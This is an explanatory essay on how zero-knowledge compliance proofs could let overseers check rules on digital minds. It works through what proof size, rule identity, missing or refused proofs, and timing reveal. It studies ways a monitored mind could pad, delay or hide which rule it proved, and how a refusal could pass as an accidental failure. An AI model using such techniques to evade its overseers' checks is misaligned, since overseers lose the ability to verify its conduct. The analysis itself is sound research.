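Combining the segment proofs into one does not guarantee that proof size hides the length of a run. The zkVM OpenVM combines them, but in the Fibonacci benchmark the resulting proof was 1,708 kilobytes for the five shortest runs and 853 or 817 kilobytes for the three longest. The overseer could still sort episodes into three groups by proof size.

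A label attached to the proof can also leak an episode's length. In RISC Zero's source code, each wrapped proof carries a label for the recursion program that produced it, such as lift or join. An episode with only one segment has nothing to join, so its proof may carry the label for lift. The overseer could then pick out the shortest episodes even though every proof has the same size. Finishing every episode's proof with the same recursion program should remove this difference.

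Groth16 can provide that final step. A Groth16 proof consists of three curve points, however large the computation. *Proof composition*, by vlayer, a company that builds on RISC Zero, lists RISC Zero's Groth16 receipts as constant-size. RISC Zero makes these receipts by checking the wrapped STARK inside one fixed Groth16 circuit. Using Groth16 directly on the mind's computation would hide less, because each circuit needs its own verification key. If a regime had one circuit for short episodes and another for long ones, the key would reveal whether an episode was short or long, even though the proofs were the same size.

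### The work remains visible

Wrapping changes what the overseer receives, but the prover still has to process the whole trace, so cost, energy and delay all grow with the trace's length.

*Unaligned Incentives* (Chaliasos, Swann and colleagues, 2025) shows how visible the work of producing a proof can be. It studies rollups, which process blockchain transactions in bulk and, in some designs, post a short proof of the result. An attacker can craft transactions with low fees that need unusually many proving steps. In the paper's evaluation, such transactions lengthened the wait for final confirmation by a factor of about 94, to more than eight hours, and cost the operator $42.26 per block. Anyone waiting for the proof could notice the extra work from the delay, even though the proof itself was short.

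Releasing proofs at a fixed time can hide the delay, but it does not change the electricity bill or the invoice for rented proving. An overseer that requires the proofs seems likely to pay for them too, and it might then see a charge for each one. A monthly total would reveal much less, since it gives only the average length.

Memory use can reveal the length of the computation to whoever hosts the prover. Over the Fibonacci runs, S-two's peak memory rose from 11 to 72 gigabytes, while RISC Zero's levelled off at about 9 gigabytes, presumably because it processes one segment at a time.

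A remote overseer who receives only uniformly wrapped proofs at fixed times learns almost nothing about the length of any one episode, even if the mind adds no dummy steps to its computation. The mind must add them when the overseer can measure the work, or when the proof system publishes a bound on the computation's size.

### A system that lists its bounds

*Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (Karthikeyan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes which bounds its system publishes and how a prover could disguise them. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is deciding whether a player can always win certain two-player games. The researchers express such questions as logical formulas, and a prover can then show that a formula is true or false without revealing how it reached the answer.

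One protocol proves that a formula is false. The witness is a derivation made of clauses, each of which joins simple conditions with "or". Every step combines two earlier clauses into a new one, until the prover reaches an empty clause, which is a contradiction. The verifier doesn't see the clauses, but it learns upper bounds on the number of steps, the number of conditions in the widest clause and the number of conditions that any step removes under one of the rules. A second protocol proves knowledge of a winning strategy and also reveals a bound on the strategy's size.

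The prover can disguise these quantities by deriving the same clauses again, using polynomials of a higher degree than it needs, or adding unused variables to the strategy. Karthikeyan and colleagues acknowledge that this takes extra work but do not measure how much. In their benchmarks, running time rose roughly in proportion to the number of steps multiplied by the width, so doubling both bounds would take about four times as long. In theory a derivation can be exponentially large, so padding every one to the worst case would be impractical.

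To hide the width of individual clauses, the prover originally padded every clause to the width of the widest, although most were narrow. The researchers then sorted the clauses into buckets of similar width and padded each clause only to the widest in its bucket. This tells the verifier more about the distribution of widths, but it shortens the computation. With 10,000 clauses per bucket, the running time roughly halved for most formulas. With 5,000, it fell by as much as 90 per cent for some.

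The researchers also say that size bounds might make the secret itself easier to find. Nobody knows how hard it is to find a derivation when such bounds are available. Unless the bounds equal the worst case for the public formula, the researchers can't rule out that knowing them helps. An overseer with a copy of a mind's program might use the number of steps in a similar way, by running the program on guessed inputs and rejecting every guess that gives a different number.

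### Dummy bytes and dummy steps

Padding a proof takes little extra work because the prover can append random bytes after finishing it, and the overseer can discard them. Padding all eight of S-two's Fibonacci proofs to the size of the largest would add 7 per cent to their total size. Running all eight computations at the length of the longest would take S-two about 2.8 times as long and RISC Zero about 3.9 times as long.

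The prover cannot append dummy steps afterwards in this way, because the proof has to cover them. According to Miden's documentation, padding involves more than filling cells with zeros, since the values have to satisfy the same constraints as the rest of the trace. *ZK-Tracer* (Cui, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the prover records instructions, results and memory accesses in several tables, then computes further values for each row to show that the tables agree. When the paper's authors profiled SP1, running the program and building the trace took 20 to 30 per cent of the total proving time. The remaining work also grows with the trace.

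According to Cui and colleagues, running a program in a zkVM takes hundreds of thousands to millions of times longer than running it normally. A dummy step that takes the mind's own processor almost no time can therefore take a long time to prove.

Hiding which instruction runs adds to the prover's computation. Privacy Stewards of Ethereum's *Private Trace* documents a zkVM mode for programs whose path depends on secret data. The verifier must not learn which instruction the program executes, so every step uses the full processor circuit, however simple the instruction. Treating dummy steps separately could reduce the computation they need, but an observer who measured the prover's work might then be able to tell them from real ones.

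### Choosing the tiers

Without padding, the eleven equally likely episode lengths in the invented regime average about 195 million steps. Padding every episode to 2^30 steps, about 1,074 million, hides the length completely and multiplies the average work by 5.5. The relative increase is largest for short episodes, since one with 2^20 steps would need 1,024 times as much work.

A regime could instead publish a few permitted lengths and pad each episode to the next one up. With permitted lengths of 2^23, 2^27 and 2^30, the average becomes

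(4 × 2^23 + 4 × 2^27 + 3 × 2^30) / 11 ≈ 345 million steps,

or about 1.8 times the original work. Three possible observations can reveal at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The table compares this scheme with some alternatives, assuming that proving work is proportional to padded length.

| Permitted lengths | Work relative to no padding | Average information revealed | Fewest original lengths in a tier |
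|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 1.0 | 3.46 bits | 1 |
| 2^26, 2^28, 2^30 | 1.5 | 1.31 bits | 2 |
| 2^23, 2^27, 2^30 | 1.8 | 1.57 bits | 3 |
| 2^27, 2^30 | 2.0 | 0.85 bits | 3 |
| 2^30 only | 5.5 | 0 bits | 11 |

The scheme with lengths of 2^26, 2^28 and 2^30 takes less computation and leaks less on average than the other three-tier scheme. Its average leakage is low because seven of the eleven original lengths fall in the bottom tier, so the overseer learns little about most episodes. But each of the two upper tiers contains only two original lengths, so the overseer can narrow a long episode down to two possible lengths. If a mind most wants to keep its longest episodes private, the other scheme may be the better choice, even though it takes slightly more computation. A two-tier scheme would take only a little more than that.

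These figures depend heavily on how often long episodes occur. If 99 per cent of episodes had 2^20 steps and the remaining 1 per cent had 2^30, padding every episode to 2^30 would multiply the work by about 91. A designer would need to know the real distribution of episode lengths before choosing the tiers. The tiers would then have to stay fixed, because if the mind adjusted them to suit its recent activity, the changes would reveal something about that activity.

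### Rounding arbitrary lengths

Real episodes would have arbitrary lengths. Rounding each one up to the next power of two increases the work by less than a factor of two, because a length that rounds up to 2^k is already more than half of 2^k. If lengths are spread evenly between two powers of two, the total work rises by about a third. STARK provers that already round their traces this way do that extra work anyway.

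Padmé, a rule for padding encrypted files, rounds more finely. Nikitin, Barman and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing Metadata Leakage from Encrypted Files and Communication with PURBs*, report that it enlarges a file by at most 12 per cent, and by less as files grow. For a length L, the rule computes

E = ⌊log₂ L⌋ and S = ⌊log₂ E⌋ + 1,

then rounds L up until its last E − S binary digits are zero. The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Longer lengths keep a few more significant digits, but the number of digits grows very slowly.

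The researchers tested Padmé on real collections of files. It reduced the share of files with a unique size from 83 per cent to 3 per cent among 56,000 Ubuntu software packages, and from 87 per cent to 3 per cent among 191,000 YouTube videos. Files grew by an average of only 3 per cent. These results depend on having many files of similar size, so a mind with a few unusually long episodes would get less protection for them.

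Between 2^20 and 2^30 steps, Padmé allows 321 different lengths and can reveal up to 8.3 bits, compared with eleven lengths and at most 3.46 bits for rounding to a power of two. Padmé's advantage is that it adds no more than about 3 per cent to any length in this range. Nikitin and colleagues describe the two methods' leakage as comparable. Both grow in proportion to log log M, where M is the greatest permitted length, but that comparison ignores constant factors. Padmé would have no effect on the invented regime, whose lengths are already powers of two.

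Padding every compliance proof to the same number of bytes is simpler than using Padmé and reveals nothing, and the S-two figures suggest it would add little overhead. Padmé saves no work on the trace inside a single STARK if the prover then rounds up to a power of two. It is better suited to long episodes made up of many equal segments. An episode of 700 segments would need only 4 dummy segments under Padmé, compared with 324 if the prover rounded up to 1,024. Across all episodes of up to 1,024 segments, Padmé leaves 76 possible segment counts, which reduces the maximum leak from 10 bits to 6.2.

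## Which rule was proven, and what a missing proof says

Even if every proof has the same size and arrives on schedule, the overseer normally knows which rule each proof concerns, because it cannot check the proof otherwise. A Groth16 verifier needs the key for a specific circuit, and a zkVM verifier needs an identifier for the program that ran, usually a hash of its code.

Knowing which rule was proven tells the overseer nothing new if every episode comes with a proof of the same rule, but it reveals a lot if only certain thoughts trigger the proof, as with the bank-account rule. Suppose a mind must prove "this episode about weapons stayed within the permitted limits" whenever it thinks about weapons, and that it does so in 20 of the invented regime's 10,000 daily episodes. The proofs hide what the mind thought about weapons, but the overseer learns which 20 episodes were about weapons and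 that the other 9,980 were not. As with the rare crisis, this is possible even though the average leak is only 0.02 bits per episode.

Blockchain designers have faced the same problem. *Zexe* (Bowe, Chiesa and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes data privacy, which hides a computation's inputs and outputs, from function privacy, which also hides which function ran. Its example is Ethereum, a public blockchain that hosts thousands of separate tokens. Even if every token hid its payments with zero-knowledge proofs, each transaction would still show which token changed hands, so each payment would be hidden only among payments in the same token. *VeriZexe* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds that the people who assemble blocks could use this information to refuse transactions in certain assets. An overseer could likewise delay or investigate episodes on a particular subject without reading any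 of them.

### Learning from the answers

A yes-or-no predicate divides all possible traces into two groups, and k such predicates can divide them into as many as 2^k, so twenty predicates allow more than a million groups. If the twenty answers were independent and each equally likely to be yes or no, about 99 per cent of the episodes among a day's 10,000 would have a unique pattern of answers.

Compliance proofs should reveal far less than this, because a well-behaved mind nearly always passes. If it passes each of twenty independent rules 99.9 per cent of the time, the answers carry about 0.23 bits per episode instead of 20. If every answer is yes, the overseer learns only that the trace satisfies all twenty rules.

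The greater danger comes from predicates that an acceptable episode could fail. Suppose the overseer wants to know how many times a mind thought of a particular person during an episode, and the number lies between 0 and 1,023. It could ask for a proof of whether the number is at least 512, then at least 256 or 768, and so on. After ten answers it would know the exact number, even though each answer revealed little. A regime can prevent this by fixing the list of predicates before the episode begins and admitting only those that every permitted episode would pass.

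A rule can also be so specific that a proof of compliance reveals the secret. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) describes how to prove that a secret system, such as a network protocol, obeys a public rule about its behaviour over time. The prover commits to the system's starting states and the transitions between states. It then publishes a certificate that assigns a number to each combination of a system state and the state of a small machine that checks for violations. A violation would require certain marked steps to recur forever. The number is an upper limit on how many marked steps can still occur, so it must never rise, and it must fall at every marked step. The zero-knowledge proof shows that no secret transition breaks these conditions.

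The verifier sees all the numbers, so it can rule out any transition that would make the number rise. Berrang and colleagues warn that in the extreme case the public rule or certificate fits only one system, and anyone able to verify the proof could in principle reconstruct that system. They leave the user to choose a safe rule and say that finding a systematic way to choose one is an open problem. A pass reveals more about what a mind did when the rule permits less behaviour, so in a compliance regime, a rule that an overseer wrote for one mind after an incident would probably be riskier than a general one.

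Public knowledge can add to what an answer reveals. In *ZKSBOM*, Sorger, Ron and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect for software. A supplier commits to the list of components in its product, and a customer asks whether the list includes one with a known security hole. The proof answers the question and hides everything else, even the length of the list. But public registries record which components depend on which. A customer who learns that the product contains the plugin express-session also knows that it contains express, the web framework it extends.

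To estimate the leak, the researchers took up to 10,000 of the most widely used components in each of four software ecosystems, installed each component in an empty project and counted what came with it. From these counts, they calculated how many further components a customer could expect to rule in or out after one answer:

| Ecosystem | After "present" | After "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo (Rust) | 120.1 | 1.2 |
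| Go | 51.2 | 0.5 |
| Maven (Java) | 35.8 | 1.0 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 17.3 | 0.4 |

A component brings all its dependencies with it, so its presence reveals much more than its absence. Sorger and colleagues regard these figures as upper bounds, since a real customer would know less about the dependencies than they assumed. They also had to assume how often a component is used by only one other component. They attribute the leak to the customer's question, so better cryptography would not remove it.

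A digital mind's processes would probably depend on one another too. If an overseer knew that recalling a certain person always activated the mind's memories of a certain house, a proof that the mind had recalled the person would also reveal that those memories had been activated. Nobody has measured such links in a digital mind, so the software figures show only that one answer can reveal many other facts when the dependencies are public.

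### Hiding the rule

The simplest way to hide which rule applies is to prove every rule for every episode. The weapons rule becomes "if this episode concerned weapons, it stayed within the permitted limits". An episode about gardening passes automatically, and its proof looks the same as any other.

The prover then has to run every check on every episode, including the test that decides whether the episode concerned weapons. If each of twenty rules added 5 per cent to the work of proving an episode, the full list would double that work. The increase could be much larger if recognising a subject required a neural network, which the prover would have to run inside the proof. Each check must also take the same number of steps whether or not its rule applies, or the trace length could reveal the subject.

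Another way is to use a universal circuit, which takes the rule as a secret input and interprets it, so the overseer can use one key for every rule. Bowe and colleagues considered this for Zexe, their system for private computation on a blockchain, but avoided it because proof systems for universal computation relied on tools that required a lot of computation. They don't quantify this overhead, but part of it is the extra work, already seen in zkVMs, of hiding which instruction runs at each step.

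If the overseer can't see the rule, a mind could choose one that every trace passes. Bowe and colleagues describe the same problem with money. When functions are hidden, a coin's recipient cannot tell whether it came from an honest payment or from a function that creates coins out of nothing. A compliance proof with a hidden rule would therefore have to show that the rule is on an approved list and that it is the right one for the episode. The second check would again require the extra work of testing the subject inside the proof.

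A mind could also prove that its episode satisfies at least one rule on a public list without revealing which. A common method uses simulation. In the colouring example, someone who knew in advance which line the verifier would pick could answer correctly without having a colouring. Here, the verifier sends one random number, and the prover must assign each rule a challenge so that the challenges add up to that number. The prover can choose all but one of the challenges beforehand and simulate the proofs for those rules. The verifier's number then fixes the last challenge, so the prover needs a real witness for that rule. The simulated proofs look like the real one, so the verifier can't tell which rule the prover satisfied.

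With this method, the proof grows with the number of rules. The proof is also too weak for oversight by itself, because an episode about weapons might satisfy the rule about gardening. Each alternative would have to include its subject, as in "the episode concerned gardening and obeyed the gardening rule". If every episode has exactly one subject, proving that one of these alternatives is true is logically equivalent to proving the whole list of conditional rules.

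### A proof about a proof

Zexe hides the rule with two layers of proof. The prover first makes an inner proof with a circuit built for the particular rule, which takes much less computation than using a universal circuit. Anyone who checked this proof would learn the rule, so the prover keeps it private and makes an outer proof that it holds a valid inner proof. As Xiong and colleagues explain, the inner proof and its verification key are both secret inputs to the outer one. The outer circuit is the same for every rule, so its key doesn't reveal which rule the prover used. RISC Zero's wrapping hides an episode's length in a similar way, but the overseer still needs to know which program ran.

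Zexe's transactions replace old records with new ones. According to Bowe and colleagues, a transaction with two old records and two new ones is 968 bytes, whatever computation it covers. Producing it takes less than a minute, plus time that grows with the computation. The transaction still reveals an upper limit on the number of records it uses and creates, though every user could adopt the same limit and add dummy records to reach it.

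The original Zexe requires a separate trusted setup for each application, in which someone generates the keys and must discard the random numbers used to make them. In a compliance regime, every new rule would need its own setup. Proof systems with one general setup avoid this, but their proofs are harder to check inside another proof. Xiong and colleagues compared three versions. The original Zexe took 14.3 seconds and 6.6 gigabytes of memory to produce a transaction. SnarkVM testnet-2, which has a general setup, took 151.4 seconds and 22.8 gigabytes. Their own system, VeriZexe, also has a general setup and took 16.9 seconds and 6.6 gigabytes, but its proof was 4.1 kilobytes, compared with about 0.5 for the other two.

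VeriZexe saves the prover time by leaving a slow final check to the verifier. The two curve points the verifier needs for that check could reveal something about the rule, so the prover first masks both with the same random factor. An implementation that left out the masking might still produce valid proofs but lose function privacy.

The invented regime completes an episode every 8.64 seconds on average. Each outer proof took 16.9 seconds on the machine that Xiong and colleagues used, so two such machines would be just enough to keep up, not counting the hardware that proves the traces. These measurements include checks on blockchain records that a compliance regime may not need, so a simpler outer proof might take less time.

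### What remains visible in Aztec

Aztec, a privacy-focused network built on Ethereum, has a similar structure. According to Aztec, the user's wallet runs a function, proves that it ran correctly, generates another proof called a kernel proof, and broadcasts the transaction. Other users don't need to learn which private function ran.

Observers can still learn a good deal from what Aztec's developers call the transaction's fingerprint. According to Aztec's *Privacy Considerations*, this includes every call to a public function and the values passed to it, every message to Ethereum, every unencrypted log entry, and the root of each data tree that the transaction read. A root is a hash that represents the tree's contents at a particular moment. If a wallet reads from an old copy of the tree, the root shows that the user's data is at least that old.

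Aztec has somewhat reduced the fingerprint. An earlier version of its page listed three things as visible: the number of new private records, the number of markers that cancel old ones, and the size of the encrypted logs. The current version describes the records, markers and private logs as padded to hide their true number. The number of public calls and the number of messages to Ethereum remain visible.

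Timing can link fingerprints to people. In Aztec's example, Alice sends Bob a private token several times, and a transaction with the same kind of fingerprint always appears one minute later. Alice might conclude that Bob's software is responding to her payments, even though she can't read the transactions.

Aztec acknowledges that hiding a private function would be pointless if every such function had its own fingerprint. It suggests that developers agree on a small set of standard fingerprints so that many functions share each one, for example by making the numbers of records, markers and logs equal to one another and to a power of two. This depends on developers cooperating, and Aztec still advises against trusting the network with valuable secrets.

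In a compliance regime, a mind's outward actions would be equivalent to public function calls. If a mind pays a bill and a proof with a hidden rule arrives just after, the overseer can easily guess that the proof concerns payments. Function privacy is therefore most useful for episodes that end without any visible action.

### When an honest mind cannot produce a proof

A missing proof does not always mean that the system broke the rule. In Berrang and colleagues' scheme, a compliant system can lack a certificate because the method is not guaranteed to find one. Provers also crash, run out of memory and exceed their time limits. Suppose that one episode in ten million breaks a rule and one in a million obeys the rule but fails to produce a proof. Only about 9 per cent of missing proofs would then come from breaches.

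Song (2026) argues in *FlashProve-Next* that a company selling access to a language model can also leak secrets when it acts honestly but fails to produce a proof. The paper is an unreviewed preprint by an independent researcher, but this part of the argument is simple enough for readers to check themselves. A company wants to prove that the model it advertised produced a given response, without revealing the model's internal values. Its hardware uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds its results, while most proof systems for AI models cover a version that uses whole numbers. The two versions can diverge in a long response, or when two possible next words are almost equally likely. The company may then have run the right model and still be unable to prove it.

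Whether a request fails depends on the internal values that the proof is supposed to hide. A simulator has only public information, so it cannot reproduce a file in which proofs are missing for exactly the requests that failed.

Even a tiny failure rate becomes visible over enough requests. If each request has an independent chance of 2^−20 of failing, or about one in a million, the chance of at least one failure in 2^20 requests is

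1 − (1 − 2^−20)^(2^20) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

The invented regime would take about 105 days to reach that number of episodes. The 63 per cent is only the chance that the overseer sees a failure. A failure with a probability of 2^−20 carries 20 bits of information, but the overseer can use them only if it has some idea which computations fail, for example from running guessed inputs through a copy of the mind's program.

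Song tries to eliminate numerical failures. The proof allows each operation a margin of error wide enough to include any rounding the hardware should produce, so an honest run always passes if the hardware behaves as declared. But a default setting in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, can break that condition. With that setting, 2,268 of 3,024 results from certain layers of a small model fell outside the margin, some by a factor of 31. After Song changed the setting, none of 392,928 blocks of computation from two small models failed. But those blocks came from only 24 prompts, far too few to detect a failure rate of one response in a million. Song acknowledges that such tests cannot confirm a claim about every possible run.

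A digital mind that ran entirely on whole-number arithmetic inside a zkVM would not have this rounding problem, but it could still have other problems that depend on its thoughts. An episode might exceed the maximum length, need more memory than the prover has, or use an operation that the proof system doesn't support. If several minds shared a proof, one such failure could delay the proof for all of them.

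### Why an outage notice does not help

An operator might try to hide a failed proof by announcing a general outage. Song argues that this "only moves the leaked bit to another channel". If the operator declares an outage whenever a secret computation causes a failure, the list of outages also lists those failures. Extending the outage to other minds may hide which mind caused it, but the overseer still learns that one of them did.

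An outage reveals nothing about the secret if the decision to announce it depends only on public information. Scheduled maintenance meets this condition, and so does a shutdown after engineers find a fault in separate tests. Song also treats crashes and timeouts as independent of the secret. That is reasonable when every proof has the same shape and time limit, but if a mind's episodes vary in length, a timeout would suggest a long episode.

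The operator could also announce false outages at random. If real failures caused one outage every 105 days and the operator added a false one every week on average, only one outage in sixteen would be real. Each outage would then be weaker evidence of a real failure, but it would still leak some information. An overseer who could provoke a failure at a chosen moment would also know which outage to look at. And the overseer would have to accept a missing proof about once a week, any of which might conceal a breach.

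### Refusing to prove

If proofs are voluntary, the overseer can also draw conclusions from the mind's refusal to provide one. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a seller who knows how many apples are in a closed box, which holds up to 100, and who may stay silent but cannot lie. If the seller says "at least six", a rational buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Every seller with any apples therefore does best to reveal the number. Economists call this unravelling, and also credit *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) with developing the idea.

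The same reasoning could apply to minds under oversight. Suppose five minds have committed 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 minor breaches, and each can prove its own number. The overseer cannot see the numbers, so it assumes that every silent mind has the silent group's average. If all five stay silent, that average is 2, so the minds with 0 and 1 can improve their standing by proving their numbers. The average for the remaining three is then 3, so the mind with 2 also gains by proving its number. This raises the average to 3.5, and the mind with 3 does the same. Only the mind with 4 has no reason to prove its number, and the overseer can now infer that number from its silence.

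The process stops earlier if producing a proof is burdensome. Suppose it is as bad for a mind as having 1.2 more breaches on its record. The minds with 0 and 1 breaches would still provide proofs, but the mind with 2 would stay silent because a proof would improve its standing by only one breach. That would leave three minds in the silent group. If the burden fell to the equivalent of 0.4 breaches, only the mind with 4 breaches would stay silent.

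Zero-knowledge proofs could make refusing to prove compliance more suspicious. A mind has an obvious reason to withhold its whole trace, which contains all its thoughts. It has less of an excuse for refusing a proof that supposedly reveals only that it followed a rule. It might reasonably object that the proof's timing or subject would reveal something more, but an overseer could dismiss this as a pretext.

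Grossman's result requires that claims cost almost nothing to check and communicate, that false claims be impossible, and that buyers reason correctly and know that the seller is informed. Compliance proofs meet some of these conditions well, because overseers can check them with little computation and a mind has almost no chance of proving a false statement. But producing a proof still takes a lot of computation, and a mind may not know whether it passes a rule until it runs the check.

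The model also assumes that buyers agree on which products are better. But a mind may stay silent for reasons unrelated to its record. It might refuse to prove how long it thought about a dead friend because it considers the subject private. An overseer that ranked every silent mind on a single scale from good to bad would misread that refusal.

If the overseer knows that proofs sometimes fail, a refusal can look like an accident. Suppose a mind refuses to prove one episode in 10,000, or about one a day in the invented regime. If one honest proof in a hundred also fails, only about 1 per cent of the missing proofs are refusals. If the honest failure rate is 2^−20, about 99 per cent of them are refusals. More reliable provers reduce the leak that Song describes, but they also make it much harder to refuse a proof unnoticed.

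One response to unravelling is to require every mind to provide the same proofs on the same schedule, so that the overseer learns nothing from a mind's decision to provide one. In Grossman's model, a law requiring disclosure would add nothing to a ban on lying, because sellers would already reveal everything. Requiring compliance proofs could have the opposite purpose of limiting minds to revealing a fixed set of facts.

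For this to work, the overseer must also ignore any extra proofs. Suppose every mind has to prove that it stayed within the limits on thinking about weapons, and one mind also volunteers a proof that it never thought about weapons. Other minds that could prove the same would then have a reason to do so, and the unravelling would start again among the minds that had obeyed the rule. Cryptography cannot stop an overseer from checking a proof that a mind volunteers, so the requirement to ignore extra proofs would need the backing of a law or an institution that the overseer could not overrule.

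## What a long record of proofs adds

An overseer that keeps every proof can study when each one arrived, even if all the proofs have the same size and concern the same rules. What it can learn from the times depends on what prompts the mind to send a proof.

### Proofs that follow events

If a mind sends a proof each time it finishes replying to a message, the arrival times show when the conversation began, paused and ended. Proofs sent after each payment, or each time the mind opens a stored memory, likewise show when those events happened. Constant-time code doesn't prevent this, because the leak comes from the decision to send a proof, not from the work of making it.

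An event can also show up as a delay in something unrelated. Every Zcash node receives every private transaction and tries to decrypt it with the key of the node's owner. If decryption succeeds, the owner is the payee, and the node then checks the payment, which adds about a millisecond on a desktop computer. *PING and REJECT* (Tramèr, Boneh and Paterson, 2019) describes an attack that used this delay. The attacker forwarded a transaction to a node and immediately sent a "ping", a routine message that calls for a reply. Because the node handled messages one at a time, it replied later if it had just found a payment to its owner. The attacker learned the normal response time by first forwarding transactions known to be for someone else.

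On a local network, the attack identified the payee with 100 per cent precision. The 1.5-millisecond gap between London and Zurich also came from this attack, and Tramèr considered it easily large enough to observe. Zcash's older payment format, Sprout, had the same flaw, but its check took less than a microsecond, which is probably too short to measure from a distance.

An overseer could try something similar on a mind whose thinking and routine replies share a queue. The overseer could send a photograph, follow it with a status request, and compare the delay in the reply with the delays after photographs of strangers. A longer delay would suggest that the photograph had set off extra processing, though not what kind. Nobody has tested this on a digital mind, and the effect would disappear if a separate processor answered the status requests.

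Monero already kept its wallet separate from its network node, but the wallet's requests to the node still revealed payments. The wallet slept for a fixed time between batches of work (60 seconds, according to slides by Tramèr and colleagues), so the timing of its requests exposed how long it spent processing, which was longer when a payment had arrived. The wallet also made some requests only after a payment, so those requests revealed it too. According to Tramèr's disclosure to the Monero project, *Exploiting Network and Timing Side-Channels to Break Monero Receiver Anonymity* (ftramer, 2019), anyone running a remote node for the wallet or watching the encrypted connection could see this pattern without interfering.

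Even when the wallet and the node ran on the same machine, an outsider could still tell when the wallet was making a request. The node locked its database while it served the wallet, which delayed its response to the outsider's own request.

Monero's developers made several changes in response, listed in *Merge pull request #6074*, a copy kept by Wownero, a currency derived from Monero. The wallet no longer repeatedly requests transactions sent to its owner, and it skips an unnecessary last request after catching up. These changes remove behaviour that depended on the secret. Another change allows a random component in some timeouts, which only makes a remaining dependence harder to see.

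### Averaging many proofs

Random noise can hide a difference in one measurement, but it shrinks when an observer averages many. Suppose two kinds of proof differ in their average time by δ, and each measurement carries independent noise with standard deviation σ. The average of n measurements has noise of only σ/√n. To tell the two kinds apart, the overseer needs about

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² σ² / δ²

proofs, where z₁ and z₂ set the chance of each kind of mistake. For a 5 per cent chance of each, both are 1.645.

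Zellic timed Penumbra's prover on two payment amounts and found that the proving times differed by about 6.4 milliseconds. With 100 milliseconds of timing noise, an overseer would need about 2,700 proofs of the same amount to tell which of the two it was. The hypothetical regime would produce that many in six and a half hours.

Because the noise is squared in the formula, ten times as much noise requires a hundred times as many proofs. Van Goethem, Pöpper and colleagues likewise note in *Timeless Timing Attacks* that the number of measurements needed depends largely on network jitter. Their attack avoids most of the jitter by making pairs of requests travel together, so that both undergo the same delays.

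If the mind delays each proof by a random time of up to a minute, the standard deviation rises to about 17 seconds, and averaging would take 80 million proofs, or 22 years in the invented regime. But for this kind of delay, the overseer could learn more from the earliest arrivals than from the average. If the faster kind of proof takes 334.80 milliseconds and the slower kind 341.16, any proof that arrives between those times must be of the faster kind. With no other noise, about 28,000 proofs would give the overseer a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, and the regime produces that many in under three days. Real jitter would make the earliest arrival times less distinct and lengthen the wait. A delay without a sharp lower limit would remove the shortcut, but the overseer could still use averaging.

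How common an event is also affects how confidently the overseer can link a single proof to it. *Stochastic Models for Remote Timing Attacks* (2025) uses queueing models to estimate how long a server spent on each class of request, then estimates the probability that a particular request belongs to the class of interest. If one episode in a thousand is a crisis, and a certain delay is ten times as likely in a crisis as otherwise, an episode with that delay still has only about a 1 per cent chance of being a crisis.

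Averaging removes only noise that varies independently from one proof to the next. If the prover's machine runs slower every afternoon, collecting more afternoon proofs will not correct for the slowdown. The overseer would need a baseline, such as the response times that the PING attacker collects beforehand.

Tramèr and colleagues point out that nobody could use their attacks on old transactions, because an attacker had to be active on the network at the time. But if a better statistical method is invented ten years from now, an overseer can run it on every timestamp it has kept.

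### Fixed traits and changing states

Averaging many measurements works especially well against a secret that never changes. Each Zcash wallet has a 252-bit viewing key for finding incoming payments, and the software multiplied a new curve point by this key for every transaction. Tramèr, Boneh and Paterson timed a million of these multiplications with the same key. From the timings, they could guess the key one bit at a time, getting the next bit right 98.4 per cent of the time if all the earlier bits were correct. Without a way to undo wrong guesses, an attacker would get the whole key right only about 2 per cent of the time.

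The researchers thought the attack was probably impractical from a distance, because they measured the timings locally and ignored the network. More noise would increase the number of timings needed, but every timing would still involve the same key. Random delay therefore only postpones the disclosure of a fixed secret, though it may do so for long enough to be useful.

The overseer can learn no more about a fixed secret than its entropy. The viewing key holds 252 bits, and once the attacker has them, further timings reveal nothing more about the key. If a mind's memory system has one of four equally likely designs, a lifetime of proofs can reveal at most 2 bits about which design it has.

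Repeated observations cannot reveal more information than the secret contains. Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026) overlook this limit in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic*. They state that the information about a fixed secret equals the information from one observation multiplied by the number of observations. Suppose the secret is a fair coin toss, which contains 1 bit, and each observation points to the right answer 60 per cent of the time. One observation carries about 0.029 bits, so their formula gives 2.9 bits for 100 observations, but the real total levels off just below 1 bit. They are correct that the chance of error falls exponentially. A majority vote among 101 such observations would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

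A changing state has no such limit, because every episode adds new information. In the invented regime, the size tier alone can leak up to 34,600 bits a day, or about 12.6 million bits (1.6 megabytes) a year. That is as much data as the text of several books, but it consists only of 3.65 million episode lengths. How much these lengths reveal about the mind's thoughts depends on how closely length and thought are connected.

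Random delay protects a changing state better than a fixed trait, because the overseer gets only one measurement of each episode. The two shortest tiers differ by 46 milliseconds of proving time, and a delay of up to a minute would hide that difference in a single proof. It would hide the difference between the two longest tiers less well, since their proving times are about 24 and 48 seconds. If similar episodes recur, such as the mind's evening reflections, the overseer may be able to group them and average their timings. Delay would then protect their usual timing no better than it protects a fixed trait.

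### Linking proofs to a mind

A regime might try to hide which mind sent each proof. Suppose 1,000 minds send their proofs under pseudonyms through a relay that mixes them. The overseer can see when each mind transmits to the relay, but not which proof belongs to which mind.

The overseer could respond with an intersection attack. Each time a proof appears under a certain pseudonym, it lists the minds that transmitted just before. The mind behind the pseudonym is on every list. If each of the other 999 has a 10 per cent chance of being on any one list, about 100 of them will be on the first list, 10 on both of the first two and one on all of the first three. After five proofs, the target is almost certainly the only candidate left. If the others transmitted 90 per cent of the time, reaching the same certainty would take about 109 proofs. If every mind transmitted all the time, the lists would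 be identical and the attack would fail.

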